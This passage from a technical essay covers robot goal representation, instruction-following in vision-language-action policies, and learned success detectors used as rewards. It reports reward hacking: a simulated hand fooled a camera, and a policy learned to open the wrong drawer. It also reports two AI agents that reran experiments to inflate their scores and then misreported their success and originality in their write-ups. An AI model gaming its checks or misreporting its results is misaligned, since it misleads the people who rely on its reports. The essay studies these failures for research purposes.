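*Representing Robot Task Plans as Robust Logical-Dynamical Systems* (Paxton, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) combines a planner with an ordered list of this kind. Each operator has an entry condition, a run condition, expected effects and a controller that moves the robot. The system runs whichever operator is closest to the goal among those whose conditions hold, and it chooses again 10 to 30 times a second. The run condition can be looser than the entry condition, which serves the same purpose as Nilsson's hysteresis. An algorithm works backward through the plan and adds to each operator the conditions that later steps need, much as Shakey's kernels did.

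Nilsson had assumed that actions usually work. Paxton and colleagues put a number on "usually". If each of *N* steps succeeds with a probability of at least *p*, the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is limited by:

```
expected steps ≤ N / p^N
```

For five steps, the limit is 8.5 steps at a 90% success rate and 160 at 50%. The proof assumes the worst case, in which every failure sends the robot back to the beginning.

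The goal in this theorem is a set of predicates that the system computes from what it perceives. If the system wrongly perceives that the goal has been reached, the predicates are still true and the theorem is not violated. The published procedure also stops permanently at the first reading in which the goal holds. A designer could avoid this by leaving the loop running or by requiring several readings before stopping.

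Paxton and colleagues tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to put objects into a drawer. In half of the tests, they pushed the drawer partly shut five seconds after the robot first opened it:

| Method, 10 trials each | Success | Success with interference | Average time with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | 60% | 0% | – |
| Fixed order, with a new plan after a failure | 100% | 100% | 83.8 s |
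| Continuous choice of step | 100% | 100% | 78.5 s |

The results show clearly that the robot needs some way to recover. They are much weaker evidence that continuous choice is better than replanning, because the difference of about five seconds is smaller than the variation between trials. Ten successes in a row are also limited evidence of reliability, since a method that fails 20% of the time has about a one in nine chance of doing the same.

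When the system ran on a real arm, people shut the drawer, shoved the robot's hand and moved the can it was reaching for. The system recognized these failures and retried the necessary steps, but Paxton and colleagues report no success rate for these tests.

### Learned conditions in the same list

The real arm located the can with PoseCNN, a trained neural network, so its conditions already depended on learned perception. Paxton and colleagues suggest that robots could also learn the conditions. Nilsson had sketched something similar in 1994, a neural network in which one layer computes the conditions and another selects the first true one. An ordered list or a behavior tree could use learned conditions without modification, because a network trained on pictures of doorways can return true or false just as a touch switch does.

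The 63% figure assumes that each check is independent, but two camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. If a shadow makes the network report a blocked doorway, it will probably do so again in the next image, so a hundred checks may provide little more evidence than one. The chance of stopping early over those ten seconds is then lower than 63%, but three reports in a row are also much weaker evidence that the doorway is blocked. The robot would get more evidence by moving its camera before it checks again.

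## Whether instructions steer learned robot policies

A programmer can replace one condition in a teleo-reactive program with a trained network and still write the rules by hand. A vision-language-action model replaces the rules too, and training determines how much an instruction such as "put the red cup on the plate" affects the robot's movements.

### From pictures and words to movements

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, makes a widely tested family of these models. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one with about 5 billion parameters, which works as follows:

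1. An image encoder turns the pictures from up to four cameras into vectors.
2. A larger network combines these with vectors for the words of the prompt. It began as a vision-language model, already trained on pictures and text.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into the next 50 movement commands, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots.
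4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a new set based on newer images.

The usual training data are demonstrations, recordings of people operating robots by remote control, each with a written label. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

```
maximize the average of  log P(recorded movements | images, prompt)
```

This formula doesn't measure whether the cup ended up on the plate. If every recording of a given table shows the same task, the model can predict the movements from the pictures alone, so training does little to make its predictions depend on the words.

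The goal is in the prompt, where an engineer can read and replace it, as with Shakey's goal formula. It may also be in the vectors that the network computes from the prompt, or in parameters that make the arm put cups on plates regardless of the prompt. π0.7 can also receive a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. In simulated tests, the simulator has a formal success condition, much like a goal formula, but the policy normally does not receive it. Researchers need an experiment to find out which of these controls the arm.

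### Changing the words, then moving the cup

Suppose a policy's training scene always has a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and the robot always puts the red one on the plate. An experimenter first leaves the scene alone and asks for the blue cup. Then the experimenter goes back to the original words and moves the red cup. There are four possible outcomes:

| Asked for the blue cup | Red cup moved | What this implies |
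|---|---|---|
| Goes to the blue cup | Goes to the new place | The words select the object, and the images locate it |
| Goes to the blue cup | Goes to the old place | The words select a memorized path |
| Goes to the red cup | Goes to the new place | The policy can locate the cup, but the scene determines the goal |
| Goes to the red cup | Goes to the old place | The policy repeats a trained movement |

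The experimenter has to record where the arm goes as well as whether the task succeeds. If the instruction is to put the blue cup on the plate, a robot that reaches for the blue cup and drops it scores zero, and so does one that puts the red cup on the plate, even though only the first was following the instruction. Rewording the instruction is a much weaker test, because a policy that repeats its old movement will pass.

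### Two harder versions of LIBERO

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles groceries and kitchenware. Its standard evaluation uses 40 tasks in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Models are tested on the same tasks they were trained on, with objects shifted so slightly that a person would hardly notice. By 2025, many models scored above 90%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, vary the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings one at a time, with 50 episodes per task. In one demonstration, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm fetched the salad dressing as before.

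On the benchmark's leaderboard, the model OpenVLA averages 97% with reworded instructions and 0% when objects trade places. π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, scores 96% and 21% on the same two tests. When the task changes, OpenVLA scores 0% and π0.5 about 1%.

The scores for changed tasks may be too low because of a flaw in the benchmark's software. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) explains that the usual test programs take the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. The robot may therefore receive the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, so a robot that follows its instruction is scored as failing. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard entries this affected. In an independent re-run, π0.5 scored 4% with the old instructions and 26% with the correct ones, still failing in about three-quarters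 of the episodes.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested seven kinds of change, and their finished benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when they moved the camera and to 37.2% when they started the arm in a different pose. Rewording the instruction lowered it only to 81.5%. To find out why rewording mattered so little, they left the instruction blank, and success on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm still tended to go for the original item.

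### When the scene gives away the task

Several 2026 studies replicate these results and show that instructions matter when the scene alone doesn't identify the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instructions from π0.5. The policy completed 56.6% of episodes in the Object suite but only 10.2% in the Goal suite, where it scores 98% with instructions. All the Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instructions distinguish them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a modified version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Given only the instruction "do something", the modified π0 scored 96.2% on Object and 5.4% on Goal.

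The effect also appears outside LIBERO. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions completed 44.6% of episodes on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with instructions.

Fang and colleagues then gave models new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes, and counted separately how often they followed the new instruction and how often they carried out the old task:

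| Model | Touched the requested object | Touched the old target | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In one suite, they also removed the old target from the scene, and average success on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of these tasks, but the arm had been going to the familiar object instead.

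This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained policy stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end. The agent had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but running right had earned the reward just as reliably. Later that year, Rohin Shah and colleagues described similar cases, including an agent that learned to follow an expert partner and then kept following a bad partner, which led it into penalties.

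OpenVLA-OFT's 78.6% fits this description, because the arm skillfully completes a task that nobody requested. Grasping at the spot where a bottle used to be, however, is a failure of competence as well, because the movement serves no goal in the new scene.

### Training that makes the words matter

In CoinRun, putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. Singh and Kanjilal apply a similar remedy to robot data. They generate 132,610 new demonstrations from LIBERO's human ones, with objects and furniture in random positions, and paraphrase every instruction. Their policy, RageVLA, also receives a list of the objects in view and their positions, which a vision program computes from the camera image.

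The table gives average scores on LIBERO-PRO. It also includes the model from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), which was not trained on LIBERO-PRO's rearranged scenes. π0.5's scores on the changed tasks come from the re-run with the correct instructions.

| Model | Reworded instruction | Objects trade places | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 21% | 26% |
| *HABILIS Brain 0* | 93% | 18% | 21% |
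| RageVLA | 93% | 59% | 52% |

RageVLA's average for changed tasks combines very different scores, from 96% on the Object suite to 20% on Goal, where π0.5 scored 22%. All of its results come from simulation, and its vision program recognizes only LIBERO's objects.

To test what guides the arm, Singh and Kanjilal also gave each object on the list the position of another, but left the camera images correct. Success on the Object suite fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. This is good evidence that RageVLA uses the positions instead of replaying a path. A wrong entry in the list can therefore mislead the policy even when the images are correct, much as a wrong entry in the world model misled Shakey.

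Fang and colleagues strengthen the words while the robot is running. Their method computes one movement with the instruction and one from the images alone, then exaggerates the difference:

```
movement = without words + w × (with words − without words)
```

Suppose the hand would move 10 centimeters right without an instruction and 4 centimeters right when asked for the blue cup. With *w* = 1.5, it moves 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 centimeter right. For π0.5, the method raised the success rate on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. If *w* is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

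A few more demonstrations can help too. On a real arm, π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of one familiar task in each scene. Adding two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket raised its success on that task from 0 to 8 out of 10. Adding two of picking up the leftmost of three identical cups raised its success on that task only from 0 to 4. Existing datasets have little variety in the wording of their instructions. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of training instructions were linguistically unique.

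Physical Intelligence trained π0.7 on much more varied data and tested whether it would follow instructions that contradicted the patterns in that data. In the training data, trash goes into a trash bin and dishes into a separate bin. When the instructions reversed this, π0.7 did far better than the company's earlier models. In another reversed task, moving food from a microwave to a fridge, verbal instructions alone were not enough, and generated pictures of the next stage were critical to success. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks seen in training and range from 60 to 80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot.

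With so much training data, it is hard to establish that a task is unseen. According to Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better with step-by-step spoken instructions. The company had not collected data for this task, but a long search of the training data turned up two episodes of robots handling air fryers.

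Instructions about what to do are also easier to follow than instructions about how to do it. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) finds that models are consistently weak at following the second kind, even when they are designed to follow instructions better.

### From SayCan to reasoning about every movement

Another line of work has a language model choose what the robot does. In SayCan, the 2022 system that broke instructions into steps, a language model scored how useful each of the robot's skills would be for the instruction. A separately trained function estimated from the current camera image how likely the skill was to succeed. SayCan multiplied the two and chose the highest product. With invented numbers for "put the red cup on the plate", when the cup is not yet in view:

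| Skill | Useful for the instruction | Likely to succeed here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red cup | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find the red cup | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

Of 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan planned suitable steps for 84% and carried out 74% successfully. The instruction clearly affected which skill the robot chose, but the robot could choose only from a fixed list. To put a cup on a plate, for example, it first looked for the cup. It ended the plan when "done" got the highest score and did not check whether the cup was on the plate.

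π0.7 keeps part of this design. A high-level policy can turn "clean the kitchen" into smaller instructions such as "open the fridge door", but these are free text instead of entries on a list. ASPIRE, another 2026 system, has a language model write and debug a program for each task. Singh and Kanjilal report that it comes close to full success on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and changed tasks with its strongest language model. In one comparison, the best models needed about an hour and $12 to $18 per task. ASPIRE also uses depth measurements and its own test layouts, so its scores are not directly comparable with RageVLA's.

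Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can choose each of a robot's movements. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give such a model camera images and ask for the hand's next position. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.6% of standard LIBERO episodes this way at its highest effort setting. Tang and colleagues also trained an open model with 27 billion parameters by rewarding it for success in simulation, without demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 1.6% to 74.4% on LIBERO and reached 57.4% on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. They compare the LIBERO-PRO result with 0.75% for π0.5, but 26% is the fairer figure for π0.5. On a real two-armed robot not used in training, the trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the untrained version succeeded in none.

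The best current systems therefore respond to new instructions, often in scenes where 2025 models would have repeated an old task. The most reliable ones on LIBERO-PRO spend time reasoning or writing code. π0.5 still outperforms them on the standard LIBERO tasks, with a success rate of about 97%.

### Shakey's problems in trained policies

Like Shakey, π0.5 succeeded in prepared surroundings. In Singh and Kanjilal's tests, it completed all 200 episodes with the target in its usual area, about 60% with the target 14 centimeters away, and about 10% at 28 centimeters. SRI's staff knew much of what Shakey depended on because they had deliberately chosen the floors, lamps and paint. Researchers discovered π0.5's unplanned dependence on the position of a bottle by moving it.

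McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", names that suggest a system does more than it does. The warning still applies to the input labeled "instruction" in a learned robot policy, since OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well on the Object suite when that input was blank. It also applies to a benchmark column called "Task" if the robot received the instruction for a different task.

Part of the goal again depends on the robot's surroundings. Herbert's soda-can goal depended on offices where most can-shaped objects were cans. When a policy is trained on one task per scene, the scene can determine the goal. Connell chose Herbert's behaviors, but a trained policy learns its behavior from regularities in the data that its developers may never have noticed.

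Open vocabulary is an advance over Shakey, whose users had to type names such as BOX2. π0.7 can often respond correctly to "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", a phrase chosen to be unlike its training instructions.

Recovery has also changed. On most of its robots, π0.7 starts a new set of commands every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so if a cup slips, the next movements can account for its new position without a separate program to detect the slip. Its training data also include failed attempts. But the arm that grasped at an empty spot shows that frequent new images do not guarantee recovery. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) therefore adds 20 kinds of disturbance during a task, such as a lost grasp.

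## Learned tests of whether a goal has been reached

A learned policy can move a robot's arm to put a cup on a plate without computing whether the cup is there yet. A success detector is a second trained model that judges whether the task has been completed. It takes a task description and images or video of an attempt, and outputs a verdict or a score. Engineers use the output to stop the robot or make it try again, to choose recordings for training, and to compare policies. They also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to do whatever scores well.

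### From pictures to a verdict

The detector that Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes is a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 52,600 recorded attempts. It works in four steps:

1. A program takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera.
2. The model receives these with the instruction and a prompt that defines success as completing the task by the end of the attempt.
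3. The model computes one score for the answer "true" and one for "false", without writing an explanation.
4. A formula turns the two scores into a probability, and anything above 0.5 counts as success.

Leaving out a small correction to each score, the formula is:

```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score for true − score for false) / 0.9))
```

If "true" scores 1.8 higher than "false", the probability is 0.88. The computation costs about 19 cents per 1,000 attempts, so engineers prefer it to paying people to watch videos. They can also skip the fine-tuning and ask a general-purpose vision-language model directly.

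A reward model for robots often outputs a progress score rather than a success-or-failure verdict. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to rate the end of an attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose this scale after finding in simulation that policies trained on learned progress scores improved nearly as fast as those trained on the true outcome, while policies trained on a learned success-or-failure verdict did much worse.

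A detector needs examples of failure, but most public robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by changing the instructions paired with videos and by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale.

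### How often detectors are right

The broadest recent test is *FailBench*, by Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026). They ran 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of successes and failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

Balanced accuracy reveals when a detector gives nearly the same answer every time. The detector RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, so its balanced accuracy was 53%.

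| Attempts tested | Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FailBench, average over its sources | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | 77% |
| FailBench, assembly tasks that depend on contact | Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 13 | 60% |
| 268 attempts by a robot type used in RoboJev's training | RoboJev | 95.2% |
| The same 268 | GPT-6 Astra, asked directly, with four frames | 93.3% |
| 459 attempts from labs and robot setups not in that training | RoboJev | 78.2% |
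| The same 459 | RoboJev's base model, without the robot training | 79.4% |

GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models tested in FailBench and appears to be much better. Gemini 3 Flash scored 71% on FailBench's sample from the collection that supplied the 268 attempts. That sample differs from the 268 attempts, so the gap in scores is only a rough measure of progress.

Specialized training helps mainly on familiar data. The larger RoboReward model had a smaller error than its base model on its developers' benchmark (0.67 points against 0.89), but it scored lower on FailBench (62% against 68%). All five specialized detectors in FailBench did worse than their base models, although two trailed by less than half a point.

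Detectors do well when the outcome depends on which object moved, but poorly when it depends on whether two things touch. In one FailBench attempt, a gripper never closed on some grapes. From one camera the grapes appear to be between its jaws, but two other cameras show them on the table. The model received all three views and answered "success". Navasardyan and colleagues examined such errors and the model's written reasoning, and found that it tended to report success when the evidence was unclear. It wrote longer reasoning for its wrong answers than for its right ones, so too little reasoning was probably not the cause.

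### When few attempts succeed

Suppose 20% of a robot's attempts succeed, and a detector is right 90% of the time on successes and 90% of the time on failures. In 1,000 attempts:

| | Detector outputs "done" | Detector outputs "not done" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 successes | 180 | 20 |
| 800 failures | 80 | 720 |

Of the 260 "done" verdicts, 80 are false, which is 31%. The "not done" verdicts are much more reliable, with only 20 of 740 wrong. The false share of the "done" verdicts depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds:

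| Attempts that succeed | False share of "done" verdicts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 3% |

Low success rates are normal at the start of training. In two real-robot experiments by Lee and colleagues, the initial policies succeeded in 5% and 10% of attempts.

The effect of these errors depends on how the detector's output is used. A robot that retries until its detector outputs "done" will end 31% of its jobs with the task unfinished. If an engineer keeps only the "done" recordings as demonstrations, 31% of them will show failures. The errors matter less when comparing policies, because an engineer who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. The measured success rate is 26%, and (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true rate of 20%. This correction fails if one policy's failures look more like success than another's.

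Raising the threshold also reduces false "done" signals. Suppose a stricter detector classifies 98% of failures correctly but only 75% of successes. Over 800 failures and 200 successes, it gives 150 correct "done" signals and 16 false ones, so under 10% are false. But the robot then repeats a quarter of the tasks it has already finished.

### Training a policy on the verdicts

The 31% figure applies to a robot whose behavior stays the same. When the test's verdict is used as a reward, training changes the policy to increase that reward, and the result depends on which situations the test misjudges.

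If the false verdicts are random, a success receives an average reward of 0.9 and a failure 0.1. Success is still rewarded more, so training still improves the policy, but more slowly. But suppose all 80 false verdicts come from one behavior that the detector always accepts. That behavior receives 1.0 every time, more than the average for a real success. A policy that discovers this behavior can repeat it on every attempt, and nearly all the "done" verdicts will then be false. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with automatic checks, states that a systematic error can be exploited only if the policy can reach whatever triggers it.

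In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using a reward learned from people's judgments of what they saw from a single camera view. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

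Trained reward models have the same weakness. In a simulated nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward predicted by a vision-language model rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

A failure of this kind can also hide behind real improvement. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with rewards from a model called Robometer. They compared it with policies trained on the simulator's own record of whether the drawer had opened, then ran the policies on a real arm:

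| Reward used in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17% | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| Robometer | 27% | 25% | 18% | 24% |
| Simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 20% | 10% |

"Wrong drawer" counts attempts that opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer was working.

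Robometer would also have passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. Most failures in the test were attempts that accomplished little, and these were easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure fell to 54%, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving far from where it started:

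```
new share of a behavior  ∝  old share × exp(score / β)
```

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, attempts that opened the wrong drawer 0.61, and the remaining failures about 0.18. If every attempt got its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. The real changes were close to this. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common if it scores higher than the average attempt, even if it scores lower than success. The average is low because most attempts are clumsy failures.

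This gives engineers a check to run before training. After the initial policy makes a few hundred attempts, they label each one and compare the detector's average score for each kind of failure with its average for the attempts that failure could replace. The check was right in all nine of the studies by Luo and colleagues, who made the prediction before training in seven of them. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube while a similar cube stood nearby. The share of attempts in which it stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, as the check had predicted.

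An imperfect reward can still be useful. With 20 test trials per task, Lee and colleagues compared three sources of reward on a real arm:

| Reward used in training | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, asked directly | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human verdicts did, so its errors evidently did not reward any easy trick enough to prevent that improvement. But the experiment used only one measure of success and did not count particular failures, such as wrong drawers, so it could have missed a problem like Robometer's.

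### Being right every time

A robot that checks its goal continuously needs a detector that is right on every check, and average accuracy is a poor measure of that. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between average accuracy and consistent correctness in language models. They used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it gives 16 correct answers, four to each variant.

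The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but passed only 86% of the groups on average. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, they would have passed 61% (0.97¹⁶ = 0.61), but they did better because their errors clustered. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

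Repeated checks can correct occasional errors but not those that recur every time. Such errors are likely to matter for robots, because 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five models, its score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

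The 86% shows that a model with 97% accuracy can get particular questions wrong almost every time. It does not estimate how often a robot's detector would fail, because these were single questions, about two-fifths of them without a picture, and Kelly and colleagues selected ones that some model had already got wrong.

### Agents that report their own success

A software agent often has no separate detector, so the agent that does the work also decides when it has finished and writes the report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that tested how far such reports can be trusted. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen.

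Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both agents implied success in their write-ups. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Both agents also made their methods seem more original than they were.

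Repeating runs and picking the best one can make a useless method appear to work. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. An agent that picks its best run has in effect optimized against its own test, much as the simulated hand did against the camera.

The transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Two agents on one task are also too few to show how common the problem is. Because of the reruns, researchers had to check every result themselves. A separate program could reduce this checking by running the finished method a fixed number of times and reporting the average, because a lucky run is unlikely to repeat.

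### Checks that fail for different reasons

A second check is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 1,000 attempts, let the robot stop only if two checks agree, each of them right 90% of the time:

| Second check | True "done" | False "done" | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| The same detector on the same pictures, repeating its errors | 180 | 80 | 31% |
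| A sensor whose errors are independent of the detector's | 162 | 8 | 5% |

Force and touch sensors come closest to the last row when success depends on contact. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but none of the 13 detectors received these data, so how much the data would help is untested.

The sensor has to measure the result, not the command. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the hand-written success tests of three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects, 40 of which accepted unfinished tasks. Some tests read the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In a task to place a computer mouse on a stand, the test passed as soon as the program commanded the gripper to open, while the fingers still held the mouse 21 centimeters above the stand. Shakey's BLOCK routine could make a similar mistake when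 it recorded a door as blocked because a push had ended.

Song and colleagues repaired the tests by measuring the force between fingers and object, matching the conditions to the instruction, and requiring success to last for one second, which rules out a stack of blocks that is already toppling. The old and new tests gave different results on up to 9.1% of a policy's attempts, so successes recorded in a simulator also need checking.

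A robot can also test the result physically, by lifting the cup it believes it has grasped or driving gently at the doorway it believes it has blocked. A result that only looks right is unlikely to pass such a test. This approach fits Roy's idea that a belief about an object should predict what happens when the robot acts on it. But the test can undo the result, for example by pulling out a plug that was only just in place.

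More viewpoints help with hidden objects, and a second camera would have exposed the simulated hand's trick. But the model must also compare the views, which it failed to do in the grapes example. An engineer could instead get a separate verdict for each view and treat disagreement as a warning. Having more models judge the same recording helps less. A majority vote of FailBench's three best detectors scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone. Cropping the picture to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 77% to 80%, correcting 223 wrong verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

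Sometimes a recording doesn't show whether the goal was reached. Chen had a person label 200 videos from public collections, and 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. Chen left these out of the accuracy figures, but a robot's detector will encounter such cases and needs a third output, "unknown". Models rarely give this output unprompted. In Kelly and colleagues' test, only 4% of the wrong answers were noncommittal.

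An engineer can create this output from the detector's probability, for instance by treating values between 0.2 and 0.8 as "unknown". If this caught half of the 80 false "done" verdicts and a tenth of the 180 true ones, the false share of "done" verdicts would fall from 31% to 20%, and the robot would have 58 more attempts to check. But the probabilities are least reliable in unfamiliar settings, where the robot most needs them. RoboJev's differed from the actual success rate by about 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in unfamiliar labs. A range chosen in one lab may therefore be too narrow in the next, and an engineer would have to reset it using labeled attempts from the new lab. When the output is "unknown", the robot can move its camera, try a physical test or ask a person.

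## Moving a symbolic goal to new sensors or a new world model

Engineers may replace a robot's camera or its whole world model and keep only the goal formula. BLOCKED(DPDPCLK,RCLK,BOX2) would then stay the same in memory, but the robot would no longer have the programs that determined whether it was true.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) defines a symbol as a name together with a referent. The referent of a predicate is a function that returns true or false, and it can be hand-written code or a trained classifier. Regrounding keeps the name and finds a new function:

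```
old:  f(old sensor state) → true or false
new:  g(new sensor state) → true or false
```

Because *g* has to preserve the goal rather than the outputs of *f*, designing it requires knowing what the goal was. If *g* had to agree with *f* whenever both receive readings from the same doorway, it would repeat any errors *f* made, such as classifying shadows as boxes. The new sensors may also distinguish situations that produced identical readings before, and the outputs of *f* can't show how *g* should classify each of them.

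### One doorway, two readings

The door DPDPCLK is 5 feet wide and Shakey's platform is 2 feet wide. A hypothetical box 2.5 feet square would block the robot if it stood in the middle of the doorway, because it would leave only 1.25 feet on each side. If the box stood against one side of the frame, it would leave 2.5 feet, and the platform would fit through with 6 inches to spare.

In SRI's documents, BLOCKED could mean either that a box stands in the doorway or that the robot can't get through. SRI's working definition, a box directly in front of the door, fits the first meaning. But Raphael and colleagues explain UNBLOCKED as "free of obstructing objects such as boxes", and the planner required a door to be UNBLOCKED before sending the robot through it, which fits the second.

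| Situation | Box in the doorway | Robot can't pass | Label from the old camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | No | No | Clear |
| Box in the middle | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Box against the frame | Yes | No | None |
| Row of chairs | No | Yes | None |

Suppose SRI had kept 1,000 labeled pictures, half of an empty doorway and half with this box near the middle. If the box is *d* feet off center, the wider gap is 1.25 + *d* feet, so the two readings differ only once *d* reaches 0.75. If the box was always less than 0.75 feet off center, both readings match all 1,000 labels, and 10,000 more pictures of the same kind would not separate them. A training algorithm would still select one reading for reasons unrelated to what the person wanted, perhaps because it is easier to compute from the new images.

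Labels for a box against the frame might not help either. If the old sensor was a light beam across the doorway, it gave the same reading wherever the box stood, so *f* had to return the same value for both positions. Labels that the BLOCK routine wrote after each push would show only that the routine had ended.

A new world model can change whether a goal is judged true, even if the sensors stay the same. Nilsson reprints SRI's rule for route planning, which treats every object as a circle drawn around its outline. The circle around this box is about 3.5 feet across. With the box against the frame, the circle leaves a gap of 1.98 feet, slightly too narrow for the platform, while the box's true outline leaves 2.5 feet. Switching from a model that stores outlines to one that stores circles would therefore change the passage reading from true to false, although nothing had moved.

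The robot's width is also uncertain. Engadget (2014) gives it as 4 feet including the sensor extensions, and at that width Shakey would touch something on its way through the doorway. But SRI's routine for going through doors used the touch whiskers to find the way, so a touch didn't necessarily mean the robot couldn't pass.

### Translating a goal between two models

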